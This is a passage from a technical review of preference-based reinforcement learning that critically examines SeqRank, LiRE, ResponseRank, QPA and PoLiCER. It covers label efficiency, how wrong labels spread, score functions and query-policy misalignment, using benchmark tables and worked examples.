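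The table shows returns for the first five tasks and success rates in per cent for the robot arm. "Independent" is MRN with its usual separate pairs, and "true reward" is soft actor-critic. The last column is root comparison's gain over independent pairs divided by the standard error of that gain, calculated from the reported spread across runs. Values below 2 could easily be due to chance.

| Task (labels) | True reward | Independent | Sequential | Root | Root's gain in standard errors |
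|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (400) | 957.3 | 862.5 | 883.7 | 907.5 | 1.3 |
| Cheetah (200) | 886.9 | 690.2 | 715.8 | 739.4 | 1.1 |
| Quadruped (1,000) | 843.3 | 353.5 | 479.5 | 728.8 | 3.6 |
| Humanoid (40,000) | 272.5 | 114.3 | 141.3 | 163.8 | 1.5 |
| Hopper (4,000) | 273.5 | 26.2 | 37.3 | 100.1 | 2.9 |
| Button (10,000) | 99.3 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 97.6 | 0.7 |
| Door (10,000) | 100.0 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 97.8 | 1.5 |
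| Drawer (20,000) | 99.9 | 65.3 | 72.0 | 89.9 | 1.5 |
| Sweeping (10,000) | 88.8 | 68.4 | 55.7 | 88.0 | 1.3 |
| Window (1,000) | 99.9 | 55.9 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 0.8 |
| Hammer (10,000) | 91.5 | 31.0 | 30.8 | 48.8 | 1.2 |

Hwang and colleagues report that root comparison improves on independent pairs by 29.0% in locomotion and 25.0% in manipulation. The locomotion figure is the increase in the sum of the five returns. Quadruped accounts for about 63% of that increase, and without it the gain would be 12.9%. On Walker and Cheetah, the gain is little more than one standard error. Hopper's return almost quadruples but hardly affects the sum, because it is only 26 with independent pairs.

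On the robot arm, the average success rate rises from 65.7% to 82.1%, a gain of 16.4 percentage points, or 25.0% in relative terms. None of the gains on the six individual tasks is convincing alone, because results vary widely between runs. With independent pairs, for example, the success rate for opening the door has a standard deviation of 41 points, which suggests that some runs learned the task and others failed completely. But the average gain over the six tasks is about 2.8 standard errors.

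Root comparison also did better than independent pairs on all eleven tasks. If the two were equally good, this would happen only once in 2,048 times. This is fairly strong evidence that root comparison helps MRN, although the size of the improvement on any one task is uncertain.

The gain on Quadruped is probably large because the return depends heavily on whether the agent learns to turn itself over. In an example from Hwang and colleagues' presentation slides, the agent trained on independent pairs never turns itself over and scores 112, while the one trained with root comparison scores 934. If many runs either solve or miss this step, a modest improvement in the reward model could change the average return a great deal.

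Hwang and colleagues also varied the number of labels on Quadruped from 100 to 4,000. With more labels, both versions of SeqRank earned higher and less variable returns, and with enough labels root comparison beat soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. They conclude that the number of extra pairs matters more than the pairs' dependence on each other. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the extra pairs, since agents with more of them also had more real labels.

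### What else could explain the gain

Root comparison changes which segments are compared as well as the number of training pairs. Nine independent queries cover 18 segments in nine separate pairs. No label connects one pair with another, so the reward model can put them on a common scale only by generalising from similar states. Nine SeqRank queries link ten segments, even if the derived pairs are discarded.

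Such links can matter a great deal in statistics. Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo (2021) write in *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* that how hard it is to estimate Bradley–Terry scores precisely depends crucially on which items are compared with which. Each item in their model has its own score, so nothing can be learned about it from items that no chain of comparisons connects to it. A neural network uses the same weights for all segments, so it depends less on these links, but it may still benefit from them when there are few labels.

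Root comparison also includes the best behaviour so far in every query. The labels therefore identify behaviour that is better than average and, occasionally, behaviour that is better still. An agent that maximises the learned reward needs accurate rewards for such behaviour. However, the reward model sees only about half as many different segments as it would with independent pairs.

Comparing the two versions of SeqRank gives a rough test of whether derived pairs alone explain the improvement. In long sessions, sequential comparison yields about 0.4 derived pairs per label and root comparison yields one. If only derived pairs mattered, and each were equally useful, sequential comparison should achieve about 40% of root comparison's gain. In locomotion it achieves 36% (an improvement of 10.3%, against 29.0% for root comparison). On the robot arm it improves the average success rate by only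 1.2%, or less than one percentage point, while 40% of root comparison's gain would be more than six points. This suggests that comparing with the best segment, as root comparison does, matters there. But the standard error of sequential comparison's gain on the arm is about seven points, so derived pairs alone could also explain the results.

The main paper has no ablation that shows what explains the gain. Two experiments could test this without a human teacher. The first would ask root queries but train the reward model on only the nine queried pairs. If the agent did as well as with all 26 pairs, the choice of queries would explain the gain. The second would use independent pairs but give the optimiser as many steps as it takes with derived pairs, to check whether the reward model simply needed more training.

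No one has yet separated these effects, so it isn't established that SeqRank succeeds because it gets more pairs from each label. Based on the information argument, the choice of queries or the extra weight on the best segments is a more likely reason than the number of pairs.

### How a wrong label spreads

The main paper does not test SeqRank with wrong labels. This matters more than it would for independent pairs, because SeqRank infers extra pairs from earlier answers, so one wrong label can produce several wrong pairs.

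If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the two labels behind a derived pair are both right only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. For a chain of three labels, this falls to 73%. A derived pair can still be correct by luck. Suppose the true order from best to worst is A, C, B, and the teacher rightly prefers A to B but wrongly prefers B to C. The program then derives "A over C", which is true. Mistakes can also create chains that shouldn't exist. With both effects included, about 84% of derived pairs are correct for three segments in random order, compared with 90% of the pairs that the teacher judged.

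Root comparison can spread a mistake further. In the ten-segment example, suppose the teacher makes one error and prefers the segment worth 3 to the current best, worth 8. The program then places 3 above everything seen so far, including the segments worth 4, 5 and 6. The next segment, worth 7, beats 3, so the program also places it above 8. One wrong label has now produced five wrong pairs. The error also raises the total number of pairs from 26 to 37, so the method scores as more efficient on Hwang and colleagues' measure.

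The damage stops there because a bad "best" segment is easy to beat. Once a good segment replaces it, later comparisons are reliable again, although the five wrong pairs stay in the training data. People also make most of their mistakes on near-ties, which do less harm. If the teacher ranks two almost equally good walks in the wrong order, nearly all pairs derived from that answer will still be correct.

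It is unclear how many wrong pairs a reward model can tolerate. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that methods based on the Bradley–Terry model get worse once more than 10% of labels are wrong. If a similar limit applies to SeqRank, the error rate among derived pairs could exceed it even when the teacher's own error rate doesn't.

Even a careful person can violate transitivity. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) says that such violations occur mainly in sequential judgements, where people may reverse an earlier preference as the context changes. SeqRank uses sequential judgements. For example, someone might prefer A to B for its speed and B to C for its smoothness, then prefer C to A because A looks dangerous next to C.

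*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), which concerns assistive robots for people with paralysis, describes human preferences as frequently intransitive, but its example doesn't show this. In the example, a user prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it might startle them. These preferences don't form a cycle, and a reward model could represent them by giving the fast, silent robot a low score. The example shows a problem with judging features separately, which SeqRank doesn't do.

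Truly circular preferences are a problem for every method in this field, because no set of reward sums can reproduce them. If the teacher also compares A with C, the contradictory labels at least keep the reward model from becoming too confident. SeqRank does not collect that comparison within a session, but infers the label and treats it as certain. A simple safeguard would be to use one label in twenty to check an inferred pair, which would show how often the inferences hold for a particular person and task.

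### Tests with people and a robot arm

Hwang and colleagues recruited 35 people to train a Cheetah robot to run as fast as possible. Five of them trained the policy and the reward model from scratch with 200 labels. The other 30 gave only 20 labels to fine-tune models already trained on simulated feedback. When training started from scratch, root comparison beat independent pairs by 47.7% in average reward, and sequential comparison did so by 38.6%. These figures come from only five people and are much larger than the 7% and 4% gains on the same robot with the scripted teacher, which suggests that chance, easier judgements or the smaller amount of training played a part.

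Participants also rated their satisfaction with each method from one to five, where higher scores meant less stress. Independent pairs averaged 2.20, sequential comparison 3.00 and root comparison 3.93, and all the differences were statistically significant. Participants said it was convenient to compare each new clip with their favourite.

SeqRank also shows the teacher fewer new clips, which may be its most practical advantage and doesn't depend on derived pairs. In a single session with 200 labels, independent queries show 400 different clips, while SeqRank shows 201. The teacher has already seen one of the two clips in every query after the first, so an answer should take less time and effort. A label budget doesn't measure this saving, so the study would have had to report how long people took per answer and how often their answers agreed with the true reward.

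The task made transitive answers likely. Participants' main criterion was how far Cheetah moved, a single quantity close to the benchmark's own reward. People who rank clips by distance will rarely contradict themselves unless the distances are almost equal. The study therefore gives little indication of how SeqRank would work for a task such as folding clothes, where people may weigh speed, neatness and care differently from one query to the next.

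The team then tried SeqRank on a real UR-5 robot arm that had to move a block to a target from a random starting point. The policy chose among eight directions of movement. It trained for 20,000 steps in a simulator and then 3,000 on the real arm. On the real arm, the reward model started from scratch and each method had 800 labels.

| | Independent | Sequential | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 34.4% | 41.0% | 50.5% |
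| Average true reward | 17.1 | 20.1 | 25.9 |
| Average episode length (steps) | 29.6 | 28.4 | 27.9 |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 75.8% | 80.9% | 84.9% |

Root comparison raised the success rate by 16 percentage points, about the same as the average gain in simulation. The arm still failed in half its attempts, and Hwang and colleagues don't report how much the results varied across runs, so it's hard to tell how reliable the difference is.

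The accuracy figures are more informative because they measure the reward model directly. The reward model made 38% fewer errors with root comparison than with independent pairs. This would be good evidence for SeqRank if all three models ranked the same set of new pairs. If each was scored on its own training pairs, the comparison would favour root comparison, because the segments in derived pairs usually differ more in quality, which makes them easier to rank.

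## LiRE: placing each behaviour in a ranked list

SeqRank uses one label for each new segment, which leaves the order of most pairs unknown. LiRE (Listwise Reward Estimation), a 2024 method by Choi and colleagues, uses several labels to place each segment in a ranked list, which gives the order of every pair in the list. The teacher still compares only two segments at a time.

### Inserting a segment by binary search

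The list consists of groups in order from worst to best, and each group holds segments that the teacher considers equal. The program places a new segment in four steps:

1. It shows the teacher the new segment next to one from the middle group.
2. If the teacher calls them equal, the new segment joins that group and the search ends.
3. If the new segment is better, the search continues in the upper half of the list. If it is worse, the search continues in the lower half.
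4. When no groups remain to compare it with, the segment forms a new group at that point.

This is a binary search. In a list of k − 1 segments without ties, the next segment has k possible places. Each answer roughly halves that number, so the search takes at most log₂ k labels, rounded up.

| Segments (no ties) | Labels needed, at most | Pairs in the list | Pairs per label | Clips in as many independent queries |
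|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 45 | 1.8 | 50 |
| 30 | 119 | 435 | 3.7 | 238 |
| 100 | 573 | 4,950 | 8.6 | 1,146 |

As with SeqRank, the derived pairs add no information to the labels, but each label carries more information on average than in root comparison. Ten segments can be ordered in 10! ways, so a full ranking contains log₂ 10!, or 21.8 bits. Binary search finds the ranking with 22.2 labels on average if the segments arrive in random order. Each label carries almost a full bit because a new segment is about as likely to rank above the middle of the list as below it. Root comparison averages about 0.7 bits per label for ten segments. The drawback of the list is that the reward model is trained on few different segments.

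Ties shorten the search. In LiRE's experiments, the scripted teacher declares a tie if the total rewards of two 25-step segments differ by less than 12.5, which is 5% of the maximum. With this threshold and 100 labels, LiRE ranks about 47 segments in nine groups, which gives roughly 1,100 pairs.

The procedure also assumes that ties are transitive, but this teacher's are not. The teacher rates clips worth 100 and 110 as equal, and clips worth 110 and 120 as equal, but would prefer 120 to 100. If all three end up in one group, the program trains the reward model to score them equally. A person who can't see small differences would cause the same problem.

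As in SeqRank, one wrong answer can produce many wrong pairs. If the best of 47 clips loses its first comparison, the search continues in the lower half, and the program ranks the clip below about 23 worse ones. Later clips can also end up in the wrong place if the program compares them with the misplaced clip.

### What the ranks show about the strength of a preference

Choi and colleagues call the relative strength of preferences *second-order preference*. A single label doesn't record it, but in a ranked list, a larger distance between two clips suggests a stronger preference.

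The reward model learns each segment's place in the list from the number of pairs it wins. At the start of training, every pair pushes its winner's predicted reward up and its loser's down with a strength of 0.5. In a list of ten, the best segment wins nine pairs and gets a total push of 4.5. The next wins eight and loses one, which gives 3.5, and so on down to −4.5 for the worst. The model therefore starts by spacing the segments evenly. With independent pairs, every winner gets the same push of 0.5, whether an excellent segment beat a good one or a poor segment beat a worse one.

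Distance in the ranked list is only a rough guide to how strongly one clip is preferred to another. If four clips have true rewards of 2, 3, 4 and 90, the list spaces them as evenly as clips worth 10, 20, 30 and 40. The order does imply that 90 is further from 2 than from 4, but any reward model that ranks the clips correctly implies this too. Rank distance is a good measure only if the clips are spread fairly evenly over the range of quality, and random clips from a replay buffer may not be.

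The experiments suggest that ranks are still useful. On a task where the robot arm closes a box, the learned reward followed the true reward more closely when the model trained on lists. LiRE also improved when the teacher made finer distinctions and declared fewer ties. On a button-pressing task with a tie threshold of 25, it did about as well as training on independent pairs.

### The linear score function

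LiRE's other change concerns the formula that turns totals into probabilities. It replaces the exponentials of the Bradley–Terry model with the totals themselves:

P(A ≻ B) = S(A) / (S(A) + S(B))

The totals must be positive, so the reward at each step is 1 + tanh(network output), which lies between 0 and 2. The probability now depends on the ratio of the totals instead of their difference.

Suppose the model predicts a 90% chance that the teacher prefers A to B, and the same chance that the teacher prefers B to C. With the exponential function, the totals of C, B and A could be 0, 2.2 and 4.4. With the linear function, each total must be nine times the one below, for example 0.5, 4.5 and 40.5. Both versions make the same predictions about the teacher, but they give the agent different incentives. Going from B to A adds as much reward as going from C to B under the exponential version, and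 nine times as much under the linear one. The larger gain from the second improvement could help on tasks where an arm collects some reward by hovering near a button but has to press it to succeed.

Choi and colleagues describe the linear reward as the exponential of the usual reward. That holds for a segment's total reward, but not for the rewards at single steps, which are what the agent trains on. The labels also don't show that rewards should differ so much between good segments, so evidence that the linear reward helps has to come from experiments.

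### Separating the lists from the score function

LiRE learns offline, from fixed recordings of behaviour. Choi and colleagues made new recordings because agents can do well on some popular datasets even with a random or constant reward. Offline algorithms stay close to the recorded behaviour, which may already be good enough. The new Meta-World recordings come from the replay buffers of soft actor-critic agents that had learned each task about halfway. On the button task, agents trained on these recordings with implicit Q-learning, an offline algorithm, succeeded in 88% of attempts with the true reward and 12% with a reward of zero, so the quality of the learned reward matters there.

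They trained the reward model on 500 labels per task, with six runs each. The table shows success rates averaged over eight robot-arm tasks.

| Score function | Passes over the training pairs (epochs) | Independent pairs | Ranked lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 300 | 40.4% | 45.9% |
| Linear | 300 | 53.7% | 74.8% |
| Exponential | 5,000 | 56.7% | 74.6% |
| Linear | 5,000 | not reported | 81.0% |

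After 300 epochs, the lists alone add 5 points and the linear function alone adds 13, but together they add 34. After 5,000 epochs, the lists add 18 points even with the exponential function, and switching to the linear function adds only 6 more. Much of the linear function's apparent advantage therefore came from the reward model learning faster.

The number of epochs also makes the evidence for the lists harder to interpret. The 500 labels give about 5,700 pairs in lists, so if an epoch covers every pair once, 300 epochs train the model on 1.7 million pairs. Independent pairs need about 3,400 epochs for the same amount of training. With 5,000 epochs and the exponential function, independent pairs reach 56.7%, better than the lists after 300 epochs. The lists still do best when both have 5,000 epochs, but they then get eleven times as much training. A fairer comparison would use independent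 pairs with the linear function and the same number of optimiser steps as the lists.

### LiRE against SeqRank

SeqRank's lists are much shorter, averaging 2.3 groups compared with 9.3 for LiRE. LiRE produces 11.3 pairs per label, about five times as many as SeqRank, from less than half as many clips. When both methods used the linear function, LiRE's average success rate on the eight tasks was 74.8% with 500 labels and 82.9% with 1,000, compared with 61.8% and 67.5% for SeqRank.

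With 500 labels, more than half of this gain comes from one task, pressing a button behind a wall, where LiRE reached 79% and SeqRank 24%. The result also depends on the score function. On the four tasks that Choi and colleagues report with both functions, LiRE averaged 39.8% and SeqRank 51.5% with the exponential function, but LiRE averaged 73.4% and SeqRank 58.9% with the linear one. Longer lists are therefore not better in every setting, at least after 300 epochs.

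On the DeepMind Control tasks, again with 500 labels and the linear function, the average returns were:

| Task | True reward | Independent pairs | SeqRank | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, hopping | 158.0 | 54.0 | 80.8 | 99.1 |
| Walker, walking | 839.6 | 677.4 | 698.8 | 822.3 |
| Humanoid, walking | 250.9 | 84.4 | 80.7 | 104.1 |

LiRE's return is within 2% of that of an agent trained on the true reward on Walker, but less than half on Humanoid. If these results are also averages over six runs, LiRE leads SeqRank by nearly three standard errors on Walker, 2.5 on Humanoid and 1.5 on Hopper.

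One of the authors also gave each method 200 labels on a new set of button-pressing recordings. With the linear function, the success rates were 43% for independent pairs, 74% for SeqRank and 91% for LiRE. The test used one person, one task and one set of labels per method, so it can't show how much the results depend on who labels or which clips they are shown.

### What changes when the agent keeps learning

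Choi and colleagues found that the linear function improved PEBBLE's performance online, but they didn't test the lists there. Their offline results suggest that lists would help less online if they had to be short. With the 500 labels in a single list, the success rate was 78% on the button task and 99% on a task where the arm pulls a lever. With lists of ten labels each, it was 54% and 70%, compared with 37% and 70% for independent pairs. If every online feedback session starts a new list, a session of ten labels ranks about six untied segments and gives 15 pairs, slightly fewer than root comparison would.

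Keeping one list for the whole run avoids this, but the clips in the list become outdated. The old comparisons remain correct as long as the teacher's standards don't change. However, once Walker has learned to walk, a new clip may rank above everything in a list of early falls and crawls. In a list with nine groups, binary search needs four labels to establish this, and the reward model could have predicted most of the answers, while root comparison needs only one label.

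Old clips also take up most of the ranks. If only seven of 47 clips show the agent's current behaviour and these are the best seven, they share the top 15% of the list. Evenly spaced rewards then differ little among these seven, although the agent needs those differences to improve further. One remedy would be to drop the lowest groups as the agent improves. Another would be to start each search at the rank the reward model predicts.

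Building a list also takes longer than independent labelling when several people are available, because each query depends on the previous answer. Each person could still build a separate list.

### Theory: when more options per query help

A teacher could also rank several clips in one query. Lee, Yi and Oh, who criticised earlier guarantees for not improving with longer rankings, prove one that does. They use the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the teacher picks the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on. For three items,

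P(A ≻ B ≻ C) = exp S(A) / (exp S(A) + exp S(B) + exp S(C)) × exp S(B) / (exp S(B) + exp S(C))

In each round, their algorithm receives a situation, such as a question to a chatbot, and chooses up to K possible responses for the teacher to rank. It selects a set with high average uncertainty, measured by how poorly the earlier answers determine the differences between the responses. The reward is a weighted sum of d known features. If every query has K options, the expected shortfall from the best policy after T rounds is, up to logarithmic factors and a term that matters less as T grows, at most proportional to

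d / √(K T)

Going from two options to eight therefore halves the bound. The paper also proves that no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall smaller than order d / (K √T). In simulations with up to ten options, adding options reduced the shortfall.

The teacher has to rank the options for this to work. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) shows that if the teacher only names the best of k options, finding a nearly best option takes the same order of queries as with pairs, however large k is.

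This result doesn't directly support LiRE, because T counts whole rankings. Building a ranking of eight from pairwise answers takes up to 17 labels. For the same number of labels, the upper bound is about twice as large as with independent pairs, and the lower bound is about the same. In this theory, rankings are therefore better only if ranking eight clips takes a person much less effort than making 17 comparisons. The theory also leaves out the main difficulty of reinforcement learning, since each response is a single choice with no later states.

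The theory and LiRE's experiments both favour splitting a ranking into pairs for training. Lee, Yi and Oh got better results from pairs than from the full Plackett–Luce loss, with less computation. In LiRE, pairs gave an average success rate of 74.8%, against 67.0% for a loss based on whole lists. However, *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), in which a vision-language model provides the rankings, notes that splitting a ranking into pairs discards its joint structure.

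### What comparing groups costs people

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues tested whether people can judge many clips at once. Their interface arranges the clips in a circular chart with similar behaviours next to each other. A person selects two groups, watches them side by side, removes any clips that don't fit and chooses the better group. The program then creates eight training pairs from groups of five and eight clips, so that every clip appears at least once. The team also tried using all 40 possible pairs, but the resulting policies often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

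Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning trained a Hopper for 21 minutes with this interface and 21 minutes with ordinary pairs. They produced 86.7% more training pairs with groups, and 10.8% of these were wrong, compared with 12.8% of the ordinary ones. The average return was 1,043 with groups and 648 with ordinary pairs, but with so few participants the difference wasn't statistically significant. Participants rated the group interface as more useful but harder to use, and one of the most successful called it more mentally demanding.

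The time saved may be smaller for less routine tasks. The team needed 2.0 to 3.9 seconds per training pair to teach three new behaviours with the interface, including time spent exploring clips. Christiano and colleagues reported three to five seconds for an ordinary comparison.

In a simulation with six tasks, groups chosen by the reward model's uncertainty produced about three times as many pairs as ordinary queries, but they did significantly worse than ordinary queries when every method had the same number of pairs. Groups chosen to cover the whole range from bad to good behaviour did best, although their lead over ordinary queries could be due to chance. The simulated teacher used the true reward to choose those groups, so a person exploring the chart may do worse. As with SeqRank, the choice of comparisons seems to matter at least as much as the number of pairs.

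### Strength from response times and agreement

LiRE spends extra labels to estimate how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) instead uses signals that may come with the answers, such as how quickly a person responds. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. But people may differ in how fast they usually answer, so the program ranks answers only against others from the same person or from similar conditions.

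ResponseRank ranks comparisons instead of clips. Suppose a person takes 1.2 seconds to prefer A to B and 2.3 seconds to prefer C to D. The program ranks the first comparison above the second and adds an artificial last item with a score of zero. With g₁ = S(A) − S(B) and g₂ = S(C) − S(D), the Plackett–Luce model gives this ranking the probability

exp g₁ / (exp g₁ + exp g₂ + 1) × exp g₂ / (exp g₂ + 1)

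If the reward model predicts gaps of 2 for the fast answer and 1 for the slow one, the loss is 0.72. If it swaps the two gaps, the loss is 1.53, although the Bradley–Terry loss would be the same in both cases. The zero item trains the model to predict a positive gap for every answer. With only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

With simulated response times, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model using 61% to 83% of the data. In the simulation without random errors, ranking each simulated person's answers separately raised the accuracy on new pairs from 77.7% to 82.1%, while ranking everyone's answers together lowered it to 73.3%.

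Real response times didn't help when Kaufmann and colleagues tested them on MultiPref, a collection of human judgements about answers from language models. The annotators had also rated categories and written justifications, which probably obscured the time they took to decide. Agreement among the four annotators of each pair was a better signal. It improved the reward model's score on an outside benchmark by 3 percentage points, and the method matched the Bradley–Terry model with about 30% fewer pairs. However, measuring agreement requires extra labels unless several people already label each pair. If the total number of labels is fixed, collecting four per pair leaves a quarter as many pairs.

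The team also trained agents on three simulated robots and a driving task, with 5,000 queries each. The signal here was the difference between the clips' true returns, which a person couldn't provide. The agents generally did better than with the Bradley–Terry model, but with five runs each, the gaps were often within the margin of error.

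## PoLiCER: asking about what the agent does now

A label can be correct and informative and still not help the agent if the clips show behaviour that the agent no longer produces. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) call this *query-policy misalignment* in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The reward model improves in states that the current policy no longer visits, but stays inaccurate in the states that it does visit. On-policy methods avoid the problem because all their clips are recent. PEBBLE lacks this protection because it draws queries from stored experience.

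Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose PoLiCER in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The method selects clips for labeling that the current policy would be likely to produce. It also resets parts of the learner when this narrow focus inflates Q-values.

### A label that the policy can't use

Suppose a Walker has learned to walk, but the buffer still holds its early falls. The program can ask about one of two pairs:

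| Pair of clips | Predictions of the three networks | Disagreement (variance) | Does the current policy do this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling over, kneeling | 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.107 | Never |
| Long stride, short stride | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.007 | All the time |

Disagreement sampling picks the first pair, whose score is 16 times as high. The label indicates whether rolling over should earn more than kneeling, but the Walker no longer does either. To walk faster, it needs feedback on which stride is better. A stride's Q-value depends on the states that follow it, none of which involve kneeling, so the label affects that value only through how the network happens to generalise.

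Hu and colleagues showed the effect on a toy task in which a point moves across a square to a goal in the corner. PEBBLE had eight labels in total, each for a pair of five-step clips. Uniform and disagreement sampling mostly chose clips from places the current policy did not visit. The agent did much better when the clips came from its latest movements.

They also give an error bound. Let ε be the average error of the learned reward over the steps that the current policy takes, and α the average error that the Q-function adds in estimating its own target. Then, averaged over the same steps,

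error of the Q-values ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

With γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 contributes at most 1. Errors in states that the policy never visits don't appear in the bound, which is the argument for labelling current behaviour.

The proof assumes that the distribution of visited states stays the same from one step to the next. That is roughly true of a robot with a steady gait, but not of an arm that reaches for a drawer once. More importantly, the bound covers only how well the agent can evaluate its current policy. To improve, the agent must also judge actions that it doesn't take yet, and the bound doesn't limit the errors in those judgments. The agent can therefore shift toward an overrated action that differs slightly from its current ones.

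### QPA: clips from the last ten episodes

The remedy in the same paper, QPA (query-policy alignment), is a small change to PEBBLE. QPA draws its queries at random from the latest ten episodes on most tasks, and from the latest 30 or 60 on the robot arm. PEBBLE's query buffer held 100 episodes in the same experiments. On Walker, feedback sessions were 20 episodes apart, so every clip in a QPA query was newer than the previous session. QPA also needs only one reward model because it doesn't measure disagreement.

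Besides changing the queries, QPA draws half of each training batch for the agent from the recent episodes and half from the whole buffer, so the Q-function is trained more where the reward model has fresh labels. After the last label, the program returns to ordinary sampling. QPA also extends SURF's cropping by cutting 20 pairs of shorter clips, each 35 to 45 steps long, from each labelled pair.

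Hu and colleagues ran every method five times with an error-free scripted teacher. PEBBLE used disagreement sampling. The table shows returns for the first six tasks and success rates in per cent for the arm tasks. The last column is QPA's gain divided by its standard error, estimated from the reported spread.

| Task (labels) | True reward | PEBBLE | QPA | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
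| Walker, walking (100) | 949 | 389 | 803 | 4.4 |
| Walker, running (100) | 832 | 234 | 468 | 2.5 |
| Cheetah (100) | 812 | 521 | 653 | 1.5 |
| Quadruped, walking (1,000) | 925 | 491 | 670 | 0.9 |
| Quadruped, running (1,000) | 660 | 410 | 496 | 1.1 |
| Humanoid, standing (10,000) | 503 | 385 | 467 | 1.4 |
| Unlocking a door (2,000) | 100 | 74.0 | 80.2 | 0.3 |
| Opening a drawer (3,000) | 91.6 | 58.4 | 65.0 | 0.2 |
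| Opening a door (3,000) | 100 | 79.6 | 84.4 | 0.3 |

QPA did better on all nine tasks, but only the Walker results are convincing individually. On the arm tasks, the gains of five to seven points are much smaller than the uncertainty.

The best evidence for the explanation comes from a test on Walker and Cheetah in which Hu and colleagues changed PEBBLE only by drawing its queries from recent clips. The queried clips became much more likely under the current policy, and the agents performed considerably better. Performance fell when 20% or 50% of the queries came from the whole buffer, which includes older clips.

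A query buffer can also be too small. Hu and colleagues suggest that clips from very few episodes may be so similar that comparing them yields little information. In their ablation, recent clips worked best when combined with the mixed training batches, and the extra crops helped on most but not all tasks.

On Quadruped, QPA at first learned faster than soft actor-critic with the true reward, then stalled when the labels ran out. The approach is prone to this because a reward model trained only on behaviour close to that of past policies becomes less reliable as the policy changes without new labels. With labels throughout training, QPA often stayed ahead of the true-reward agent and reached a higher score on Quadruped running.

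The team also gave 100 labels of their own for Cheetah, split between two people, and QPA again beat PEBBLE. Unlike the scripted teacher, the human teachers did not prefer a Cheetah that lay down and slid forward to one that stood still, and their agent ran more naturally.

### Scoring clips by their likelihood

PoLiCER uses an experience's likelihood under the current policy to judge whether it still represents the agent. An episode's age is only a rough guide. If the policy changes quickly, a clip from 10,000 steps ago may already be outdated, but an agent that has stopped improving may still behave as it did 100,000 steps ago. Heo and colleagues argue that many ways of choosing queries fail because they pick old experiences with a low likelihood, which no longer show how the agent behaves.

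Likelihood is easy to compute because soft actor-critic's policy is a probability distribution over actions. The usual measure for a segment of H steps is the sum

log-likelihood = log π(a₁ | s₁) + log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + log π(a_H | s_H)

where π(a | s) is the probability density that the current policy gives to the recorded action in the recorded state. Hu and colleagues used a log-likelihood of this kind to diagnose misalignment, and PoLiCER makes likelihood the basis for choosing the queries.

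Suppose a robot has one motor, and in every state of a clip its policy draws the torque from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2. The log-likelihood of a recorded torque of 0.6 is 0.125 below that of the most likely action. For a torque of −0.3, recorded when the robot still pushed the other way, the difference is 8. If every step in a 50-step clip differs by the same amount, the totals are about 6 and 400. The measure therefore separates old behaviour from new sharply, even when individual actions don't look far apart.

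However, this sum measures only whether the policy would take the recorded actions in the recorded states, not whether it would ever reach those states. An old clip of a Walker twitching on the floor gets a high score if the current policy would twitch the same way there, even if the Walker no longer falls. Selecting clips by recency has the opposite weakness, since the agent reached those states recently but may now act differently in them. A program could use both criteria by ranking recent clips by likelihood.

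### Why this makes guidance too local

Heo and colleagues warn that policy-aligned queries alone give overly localised guidance. The model overfits to the experiences behind its early labels, and the agent overestimates the value of its actions.

Suppose the first labels teach the reward model that a Walker should lean forward, because the clips that lean more also move faster. The agent then leans in everything it does, so both clips in every aligned query show a leaning robot. If the reward model gives 0.2 too much per step for leaning, the excess is 10 in each 50-step clip and cancels out, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the clips' total rewards. The reward model can still learn from the teacher's answers which leans are better, but not that it rewards leaning itself too much. In the Q-value, the same excess of 0.2 per step adds up to 20.

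An old clip of an upright Walker would immediately expose the error. Misaligned queries are therefore sometimes useful, because they can provide a contrast after a policy has settled into bad behavior.

### Resetting the reward model and its Q-function

PoLiCER addresses this problem with a *dynamic reset*, which replaces a network's trained weights with fresh ones. It uses the output of the critic, the Q-function in actor-critic algorithms, to decide when to reset a reward model and its Q-function together. It keeps the teacher's labels and the agent's experience, so the networks can learn again from a much broader collection than they had at the start.

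Checking the critic for overestimation makes sense because a Q-value that is 20 too high is easier to notice than a reward that is 0.2 too high. Resetting the reward model and the critic together also makes sense, since the old critic would keep its inflated Q-values for some time under a new reward model. Selective resets limit the disruption, since an agent that lost all its value estimates at once would have little to guide it.

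A reset requires no new labels, but it requires more training, and performance may dip while the new networks catch up. It also can't supply information that the labels lack. If every labelled pair shows two leaning robots, a new reward model can fit the labels perfectly and still overrate leaning. Resets should help most when later labels already contradict the early ones and the old weights are slow to adapt. STAR intervenes more gently, by pulling the policy towards familiar actions at every update. This wouldn't help the leaning Walker either, because its familiar actions are the ones that make it lean.

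Heo and colleagues report that PoLiCER consistently outperforms existing preference-based methods on a range of locomotion and robot-arm tasks. These results support the combination as a whole. Attributing the improvement to the likelihood score in particular would require comparing it with QPA's simpler rule while both use the same resets.

*Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses narrow guidance by adding variety. Its agent explores rarely visited regions close to its current behaviour, and the queries mix familiar clips with unfamiliar ones. This is consistent with the finding that queries from the whole buffer hurt QPA, because those queries included the agent's old behaviour, while these cover regions the policy may visit next.

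### SENIOR: clips that move in different directions

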